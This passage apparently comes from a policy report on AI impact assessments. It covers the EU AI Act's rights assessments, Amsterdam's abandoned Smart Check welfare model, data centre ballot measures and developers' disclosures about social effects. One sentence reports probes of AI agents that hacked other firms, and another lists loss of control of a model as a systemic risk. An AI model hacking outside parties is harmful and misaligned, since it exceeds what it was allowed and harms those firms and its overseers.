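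Some critics dislike the delay because it changes too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time. White & Case likewise tells clients that the extension does not materially reduce the work they must do.

The argument for delay is weaker for Article 27 than for the duties on developers. A bank does not need a technical standard to describe how its loan officers use a score, or to count how many recent arrivals it refuses. But it does need information from the developer, whose duty to provide it moved to the same date. The rights assessments alone could have started in August 2026, but many would have lacked detail.

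The claim that protection stays at the same level is true of the final requirements, but not of the sixteen months before they apply. An applicant refused a loan in early 2027 can still rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, although the EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. But because of the delay, the bank does not yet have to look for the problem before it refuses anyone a loan, though it can do so voluntarily.

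### What deployers do not know

One objection to Article 27 is that it puts the duty on the wrong organisation. The bank did not build the scoring software, and the developer may refuse to disclose the training data or how the software weights each input. Without this information, a deployer may be able to write little about the system's risks beyond what is in the developer's sales material.

The act deals with part of this problem. Under Article 13, developers must give deployers information about a high-risk system, and deployers must take it into account when they describe the risks. The bank can also learn a good deal without access to the software's workings, as it did when its test on old loans revealed the gap between recent arrivals and other customers. Such a test cannot show whether people the bank refused in the past would have repaid, but the developer would have the same difficulty.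 The developer also cannot know how often this bank's loan officers overrule a score.

A small town council with few past cases and no statistician is in a much weaker position. Before signing the contract, it could make the developer's cooperation a condition of buying the software. If the developer refuses, the council should record the risk as unknown and treat that as a reason not to buy. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring answer would instead treat the unknown risk as low.

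### Whether anyone can grade a right

A lawyer might object that a bank either discriminates unlawfully or does not, so a "medium" risk to equality is meaningless. Worse, grading risks to rights on a scale can make a violation look like a manageable business risk. Engineers routinely accept a small chance that a component will fail, and a manager who sees a table of coloured grades may come to think about rights the same way.

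However, Mantelero's method grades the risk to a right, not the right itself. Before the bank uses the software, nobody can be certain how many people it will wrongly refuse, so assessors have to make some estimate of likelihood. Courts also consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* suggests that assessors could examine the impact on rights directly, given a suitable approach to legal risk. Grading is a defensible way to decide what needs attention first, as long as a separate legal judgement follows.

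The grades are still less precise than they look. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether losing a loan is a medium or a high harm, and the answer may depend on whether the applicant wanted the loan for a holiday or for a car to get to work. Assessors also have little experience to draw on. Existing methods cover one right or a group of related rights, according to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, while Article 27 seems to require a review of every right that a system might affect. The ADAPT Centre also finds it unclear how anyone is meant to balance innovation against rights under the act.

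Assessing rights one by one can overlook people who face several disadvantages at once. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine whether the assessment is adequate for such people in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*. The bank's software might treat women and recent arrivals each acceptably on average, but refuse a large share of recently arrived women. Grading each right separately would not reveal this unless the bank had also tested results for recently arrived women.

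### Whether a template invites box-ticking

Standard forms encourage people to fill them in quickly. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist, and says it should inform the decision to deploy a system rather than justify that decision afterwards. Software makes this worse in one respect, because a tidy exported report can look just as convincing whether its author spent three weeks or twenty minutes on it. APDCAT tells users of its program that the results depend on the information they enter.

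FRA's interviews suggest that deployers without a template have often overlooked rights altogether. The people FRA interviewed asked for templates or questionnaires, training and clearer guidance, according to BioDiritto. A common form also makes it easier for a regulator to compare assessments from fifty banks and notice if one reports no risks to anyone.

The quality of the form depends on whether its questions demand evidence. A bank can answer "Do you have human oversight?" by ticking a box, and FRA's report found that human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard anyway. If the form asked how many low scores the loan officers overruled during a trial, and what happened to those applicants, the bank would find it much harder to answer without doing a real assessment. The Commission could also ask what result would have persuaded the bank not to use the software, because a bank that cannot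 think of one had probably made its decision before the assessment began.

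## Communities and who speaks for them

A bank can complete the EU's rights assessment without speaking to any applicants, and a Canadian department can earn its 15% deduction without consulting anyone. Advocates of the sociotechnical approach think the people a system affects should help assess it, but that leaves open who those people are, who can speak for them and how much of the decision should be theirs.

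In an assessment, a community is a group of people whom a system or project affects in similar ways. Officials can find the people who live near a data centre, and those neighbours can find one another. Welfare applicants across a city have in common only how the city treats them, so most never meet, and many do not know when software has scored them. Participation means involving a community in an assessment, which can range from telling its members about it to giving them a share of the decision.

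The usual scale for participation comes from the American planning specialist Sherry Arnstein, who had seen federal urban programmes claim to involve poor residents while officials still made the decisions. Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" describes eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents have. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism, because residents may be heard, or even get a few committee seats, but cannot make officials act on what they say. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents have some or all of the decision-making power.

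Suppose the welfare office wants to involve claimants in its plans for the fraud software. It could inform them with a leaflet, or consult them by asking for comments and then deciding for itself. To share power, it would have to give up some control, for example by agreeing to switch the software on only if claimants' representatives consent.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, since neither residents nor officials all think alike. It also makes informing sound worthless, though a leaflet that explains how to appeal can be useful. The ladder still helps in checking an organisation's claims. For example, an office that runs a survey and calls it a partnership has placed itself two rungs too high.

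### Knowledge and legitimacy

Affected people often know things that experts do not. A data scientist might find that applicants with many past addresses make more errors on their forms. A claimant who has spent a year on friends' sofas could explain that the addresses signal having nowhere to live. Kersing (2026) quotes a Dutch welfare recipient, Ceylan, who compares benefits to a trap and wants to see every file, notification and note that the municipality holds. An assessor could confirm that the municipality had published a privacy notice without learning that claimants suspect it of keeping notes on them.

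The argument from legitimacy would hold even if officials already knew all this. A welfare office can stop somebody's rent money and search their bank statements. People subject to that power have a claim to some say in how officials use it.

If participation is meant to make a decision legitimate as well as informed, claimants' objections can count even when they contain no new facts. If the office needed only their knowledge, it could interview twenty of them and then do as it liked. But legitimacy does not automatically give claimants a veto, because taxpayers, who fund the benefit, also have a stake, and an elected council answers to both groups.

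### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software much like the welfare office's. Caseworkers in the city check benefit applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

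It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, after using an algorithm to help select them. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, and other employees investigated it and made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*,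 the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. It also completed several impact assessments, including FRAIA, the Dutch government's rights assessment.

In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the members advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, they objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The members' letter said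 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so they considered the whole method disproportionate. The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on.

Two months later it found that the model was biased. To check, the city had run it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts had investigated them again without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the result depends on the definition of bias. These are its figures for the original model:

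| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

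That choice can leave non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. No calculation can show which kind of equality is fairer, so claimants have as much right to an opinion on such questions as data scientists do.

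To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from Westerners. It did the reverse among applications that had not. The original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and the reweighting nearly closed this gap. But the city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

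### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, starting in mid-2023 (published accounts disagree about the month). The nationality bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a real problem than under the old process.

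Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations happened because the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

In the more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its code and data. However, it had to rely on city staff to run its tests on the confidential records, and the staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

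"Inconclusive" may be a fair verdict on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 45 of the men and 55 of the women. Women were then wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly a third of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 180 of the men and 220 of the women, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would produce one at least that large only about one time in fifty.

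Members of the team wanted about another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the assessment work?

On the favourable reading, it did, because the city set out to measure bias, found some it could not explain and dropped the project after four years of work. Other governments have been much less careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

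On the unfavourable reading, the assessment failed in March 2022, when the city continued after the people the assessment was meant to protect told it to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that the city had used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would very likely have expanded it, since some of the team wanted to continue even after the bad results. The Participation Council's basic objection, that the city should not score every applicant to catch a few, would have been just as strong. But the council had no power to stop the project, as poor results on the bias tests could. Its advice did change the inputs, so the city really consulted it, but did not give it a share in the decision.

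This does not mean that 15 unelected people should have had a veto. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. Amsterdam's elected councillors had a stronger claim to decide, but the city asked its data scientists, lawyers, consultants and claimants first. The councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and they did not agree to end the project until the April after Groot Wassink had stopped it.

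Ending Smart Check also left claimants with the old process. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said members had always considered the existing system discriminatory. They would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living and the endless paperwork. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city did not consult claimants until roughly two years into the project, too late for them to suggest a different project.

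### Systems that almost nobody examines

Amsterdam had analysts, journalists and a claimants' council, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes places where a system can score millions of people without any published scrutiny. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America. The paper counts fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

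The paper draws on six engagements by Eticas, the auditing organisation that published it:

- an audit of Robot Laura, which predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will get worse
- an audit of a Latin American country's system for scoring children's risk
- an audit of a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies
- a set of rapid reviews during the pandemic
- thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific
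- a regional study for the UN Development Programme

The children's system scored 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables. Its developers trained it to predict whether a child would enter a programme that separated them from their family, because they could predict that outcome best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, and the system also missed about one in four of the children who did enter one. It scored children aged 16 and 17, and children with no parental information on file, although the developers had excluded both groups from its training.

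The records probably also undercounted migrant children, many of whom had no national identity number. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call such omissions registry gaps. An assessor who works only from the records will miss the same people the model misses, and so needs evidence from those the state has failed to register. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody released it, so affected families could not use even the evidence that existed.

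The paper also calls state capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to act on a system's output, "the binding constraint". A landslide warning on a dashboard protects nobody if the state has no way of getting it to the village.

However, the paper attributes the rarity of audits to a lack of funding rather than a lack of capacity. Auditors exist where somebody pays for audits, and no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent audit as a condition of funding. The evidence is fairly good, since small teams completed all six engagements on modest budgets, and each happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay. But Eticas sells audits, and the first author is president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so they have an interest in recommending more audits. Funding for audits also would not by itself pay for anybody to carry the landslide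 warning to the village.

Communities have occasionally forced an examination themselves. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system in court. The system was supposed to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations found that its users had searched for more than 15,000 others. In 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional.

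### Voters and data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Ohio had 21 of the measures, as Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, explains. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, according to the Ballotpedia count in Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. The industry won only one. (Other trackers counted slightly differently, but also found a single exception or very few.)

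Some of these votes were advisory. In others, residents could ban a project outright, which gave them more power than any Amsterdam claimant had. Residents worried about noise, water, pollution and electricity bills. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been raising such concerns for years.

When residents get a say only after a project has been approved, using it can be expensive. In 2025 Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning to allow data centres, and the developer Prologis began work on one that would draw 250 megawatts. This November about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued nine days later, arguing that the city could not apply the ban to a project that already had its permits. Lawyers for local taxpayers disagree, according to *Developer sues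 Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026). If the city had asked its residents before it changed the zoning, a refusal would have cost everyone much less.

Courts have stopped other communities from voting. In September, Ohio's Supreme Court blocked a data center ballot measure in Wilmington (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). A Maryland judge sided with developers who argued that Frederick County residents had no right to a referendum on a data center zone (Law360, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

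The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Residents learned of a large data centre about three weeks before construction began in September 2025, according to Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* that the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, that July. The company says it holds more public meetings than the law requires.

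Swartz's group proposed something close to an impact assessment, which would have required large projects to have an independent technical review, more public information, at least one hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105. The mayor had argued that it would burden such a small city financially and affect other businesses. The proposal's supporters blame the opposing campaign for the defeat (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

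The Harwood amendment would not have applied to the data centre already under construction, so residents who were angry about it had little to gain. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that voters like bans and dislike assessments. But voting does differ from assessing. A town can ban a data centre without anybody measuring the noise, and it can ignore the interests of people elsewhere, including those in the next town, where the developer may go instead. After Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban earlier in the year, an industry group told Governing that the result "sends a signal that the area is closed for business".

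A vote also needs a list of voters. The electoral roll provides one for people near a proposed site, but nobody has a list of the people a fraud model will wrongly flag next year.

### Unrepresentative, unpaid and slow

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, and Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients. People who join such bodies have more time and stronger opinions than most, and some of them represent organisations. Their unrepresentativeness is a serious objection to giving them the final decision, but a weak objection to listening to them, because a claimant who points out a discriminatory input is useful however unusual that claimant is. Similarly, the visa applicants on Reddit were not a representative sample, but they revealed missed weddings.

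If the city needs numbers, it can add a survey, but it has to ask the people the software would score. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical about automated decisions, so a survey of all residents would probably make the software look more popular than it is among those it would score. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* also describes informal interviews in parks and community centres, which reach people who would never volunteer for a panel, although such interviews are hard to do on a large scale.

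Participation takes a lot of time, and the people with the most at stake are often the least able to afford unpaid work. Paying them is not a large expense. Paying 15 people €50 an hour for three meetings, at six hours per meeting including preparation, would cost €13,500, or about 2.5% of what Smart Check cost.

Delay is a stronger objection for some systems than for others. The Participation Council took about six months of a four-year project to reach its view, but six months would be far too long for a small change to an existing tool. A standing panel could work faster because its members would already understand the technology. Amsterdam has had one since 2024 for a project that recognises objects in street images, and the panel's members work alongside the developers throughout.

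The most worrying objection is that officials can use participation to make a settled plan look as if the public had approved it. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with "a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, although they advised stopping it. The English version of the Algorithm Register entry omits that advice. It marks the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the staff.

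An organisation can make this harder by publishing the participants' advice in full, with a written reply, before it decides. It should also tell participants at the start which parts of the plan they can change. If the welfare office has already signed the contract and nothing can change, it should send claimants the leaflet without calling it a consultation.

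## General-purpose models: what is reported about their social effects

Amsterdam knew that the people Smart Check would wrongly flag would all be applying for benefits in the city, though it could not list them. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about whom its model will affect, because it builds the model for many uses and other people choose most of them after release. A caseworker might use the model to draft a letter refusing a claim, and the claimant might use the same model to write an appeal.

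An impact assessment normally starts from a definite project. The gas company in Wyoming had a site and a permit application, and an assessment under Article 27 begins by describing the process in which the deployer will use the system. When a developer releases a general-purpose model, there is no such process to describe, and almost anyone could be affected. The developer can still study the model itself, so it matters how much that can reveal about its social effects.

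### Two levels of evaluation

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) sorts social effects by where an evaluator has to look for them. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues developed the scheme in workshops with people from companies, universities, civil society and government.

Seven categories concern the "base system", meaning the model and its components before anyone applies them to a particular use. Four of these cover the model's stereotypes, its handling of culturally sensitive content, how well it works for different groups, and whether it leaks private data. The other three cover the money, energy and human labour that went into it. The base level is broader than the capability layer in Google DeepMind's three-layer scheme because it includes how the developer made the model as well as what the model does.

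Five more categories concern people and society: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment. These effects depend heavily on how people use the system. For example, a tester can compare the quality of a model's answers in Somali and English. Whether worse answers in Somali cause people to lose benefits depends on whether a welfare office uses the model with Somali speakers and whether they can ask for an interpreter.

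The two levels also need different methods. To study trust, Solaiman and colleagues suggest repeatedly surveying people in several countries, which is slower than running a benchmark and cannot begin until people have a system to trust. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* adds that people may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it, an effect that nobody could discover by questioning the model.

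Base-level tests are still worth doing because some findings, such as a model that recites private medical records, would be unacceptable in any setting. The two lists also overlap. The environment appears in both because the electricity used to train a model is a fact about the model, while a water shortage near a data centre depends partly on the town.

### What developers report at release

The base level is the easier half, and developers have most of the information they need for it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how much of that information they publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested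 both their own models and other people's.

Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each of Solaiman's seven base-level categories. A report got 0 for bias if it did not mention an evaluation of bias, 1 if it vaguely stated that the developer checks for bias, 2 if it gave a result on a named benchmark, and 3 if it explained the method well enough for a reader to understand the result in context. A developer could get 1 for energy and money just by naming its chips and how long they ran, because outsiders could make an estimate from that. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

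| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

(A third-party source that tested several models counts once for each.)

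Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) included any information about the people who label training data and moderate content. Developers often outsource this work to badly paid people, some of whom spend their days looking at violent or abusive material. No third party supplied the missing information, presumably because outsiders cannot learn what labellers earned by testing a chatbot.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party reports averaged 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a developer that left out energy got a zero for it, while a researcher who published a paper on bias was not marked down for leaving out energy. The team also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from its literature search, which favours third-party reports because reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. The study's tables imply that developers averaged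 about 1.7 at release on the dimensions they mentioned. Much of the gap therefore comes from developers saying nothing, which happened in two-thirds of the possible cases. The gap is still large on six of the seven dimensions in a statistical model that allows for country, type of organisation and year, but that model relies on the same zeros.

Scores also differ a good deal between developers. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 and Meta's 1.18, while OpenAI's averaged 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. The three xAI releases scored zero on everything.

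### The decline, and a partial recovery

Developers now report less about their models' environmental cost and bias. The average score for reporting environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32. These quarterly averages can mislead, because newer and less forthcoming developers joined the sample and the environmental score rose somewhat in late 2024 before falling again. But Reuel and colleagues also compared developers' recent models with their earlier ones. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. They found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

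In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The average for bias recovered to 1.09, and those for sensitive content and privacy also rose. The average for environmental cost fell further, to 0.18, and nobody reported on labour. Only eleven models came out in that quarter, so a few conscientious developers could account for the overall rise.

The team interviewed ten people to find out why reporting is so thin. Seven worked for companies or non-profit organisations, two at universities and one in civil society. An employee of one company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms preferred to say nothing. Another said that evaluations are often done only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law, and that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Concern for reputation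 also helps explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. A chatbot's racist rant embarrasses its developer in public, but customers never see the working conditions of the people who labelled its data.

These accounts are plausible, but ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts cannot represent an industry. The interviewers also had instructions to show interviewees graphs of the trends before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged them to find one. The best evidence that priorities changed is that developers used to report environmental impacts in detail, so they are evidently able to. A lack of good methods is a more credible explanation for gaps in reporting on privacy and labour.

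A high score does not mean that the evaluation was good. A developer could earn a 3 by carefully describing a useless test, or a sound test that its model failed. Reports can also come late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, which was useful to researchers but too late for a customer choosing a model.

The study also leaves out Solaiman's second level. A developer could score 3 on all seven dimensions without telling the public whether caseworkers had lost their jobs or claimants had followed bad advice.

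### Studying people who use the models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can study conversations with the model to learn how people use it. Anthropic reports such findings in a series called the Economic Index. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) used its model Claude to answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. The questions covered the skills involved, the complexity of the task, how independently Claude worked, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. This method makes it practical to examine a vast number of conversations, but its measure of success relies on Claude's assessment of its own work.

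In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and got successful responses more often. The company suggests they may have learned to use it well, but people who get poor results may also give up and disappear from the data. If the skill does build with practice, inequality could grow because people and countries that started early would have an advantage. According to The Decoder, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of use after adjusting for population, up from 45% in the previous edition.

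Transcripts are less informative about jobs. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that 68% of Claude's observed use was on tasks that a language model could in theory do alone, and 3% on tasks it could not do. These figures show which tasks people use Claude for, but not how that use affects jobs. A teacher who saves an hour by having Claude write a quiz could leave the same transcript as a publisher that has dismissed its quiz writer.

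In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside people's sessions. In April it had begun a survey asking how people thought AI was changing their work and opportunities. This sensible addition moves the research towards Solaiman's second level, but a survey of users will still miss people who are affected by Claude without using it, such as a translator whose clients now use it instead of her.

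Public institutes can study people beyond a single company's customers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the British census. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The institute also examined a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Character.AI. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. The posts show that some users experience dependence, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because the forum attracts enthusiasts and people complain on forums whenever a popular service fails.

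The institute's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, different participants researched political issues either with a chatbot or, for comparison, by searching the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The institute says some other studies have found otherwise.

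It also tested models instructed to persuade. Larger models changed people's minds more, and extra training for persuasion increased the effect further, but the most effective techniques tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The voters' experiment is therefore reassuring about chatbots that try to inform people, but less so about chatbots built to campaign.

The UK AI Security Institute chooses to focus on effects closely tied to what models can do, and leaves aside more diffuse economic and environmental ones. That is reasonable for a body that works mainly on security. But as a result, the randomised trials are about conversations, while the studies of work come from a company that sells the model and has data only on its own customers.

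### What the EU requires

The EU has specific rules for general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of these models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced ones. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter expected it to apply to between five and fifteen companies.

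The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Developers must always assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

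Manipulation is the only one of the four risks that is mainly about social effects. For other risks, the developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must draw on the chapter's examples, which include mental health, discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The developer then examines each risk and decides whether it is systemic.

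That decision leaves developers a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer is assessing emotional dependence on its chatbot. It would have to list the risk to public mental health, but it could argue that people also became attached to older and much simpler chatbots, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. If it concludes that the risk is not systemic, the chapter requires nothing further. It could make a similar argument about job losses that come from many ordinary models at once. The argument might be right, since this part of the law is meant to control the most powerful models, but the effect on people would be just as large.

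If the developer keeps a social risk on its list, it has more freedom than with the four specified risks. For those four, it must define measurable levels of capability and decide what protections each level needs. For other risks, it can choose different criteria if capability levels do not suit. This is sensible, since nobody knows which capability score corresponds to a dangerous amount of loneliness, but it makes the result harder to challenge. The developer can also gather evidence by whichever methods it considers appropriate. The chapter lists surveys, interviews with lay people and community consultations, along with web searches and literature reviews.

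Before it puts a model on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the underlying law. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, even for just refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

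The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers held in reserve. The first formal cases may have little to do with social effects. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic concern AI agents that hacked other firms.

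The Commission has pursued one prominent social harm under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than under the AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared there, some of which may have shown children. A platform is at least a specific setting, with known users and a company in charge.

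### Who should assess

Developers object that they cannot assess uses they have not chosen and may never hear about. This is largely true before release, but afterwards it depends on how they distribute the model. Anthropic can sample Claude's conversations down to the hour, so it cannot plausibly claim to have no idea how people use Claude. But when a developer lets anyone download its model, other people run it on their own computers and the developer never sees the transcripts.

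Deployers, by contrast, can test a general-purpose model but not look inside it, like the bank with its credit-scoring software. A general-purpose model may also change when its developer updates it. A welfare office that had checked whether the model's summaries of claimants' files left out medical evidence would then have to check again.

Independent researchers can test many models on the same questions, and on bias they already do this better than most developers. Developers still have reason to do their own testing, because outsiders can rarely start until a model is public. A stronger reason is that some facts are known only to the developer. Anthropic's nine release reports in the ICML study had nothing on environmental impact, and the researchers found no third-party results on it for Anthropic's models either. An outsider would need to know how much computing a developer used and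 where, and one interviewee complained that some data-centre operators will not even disclose a postcode.

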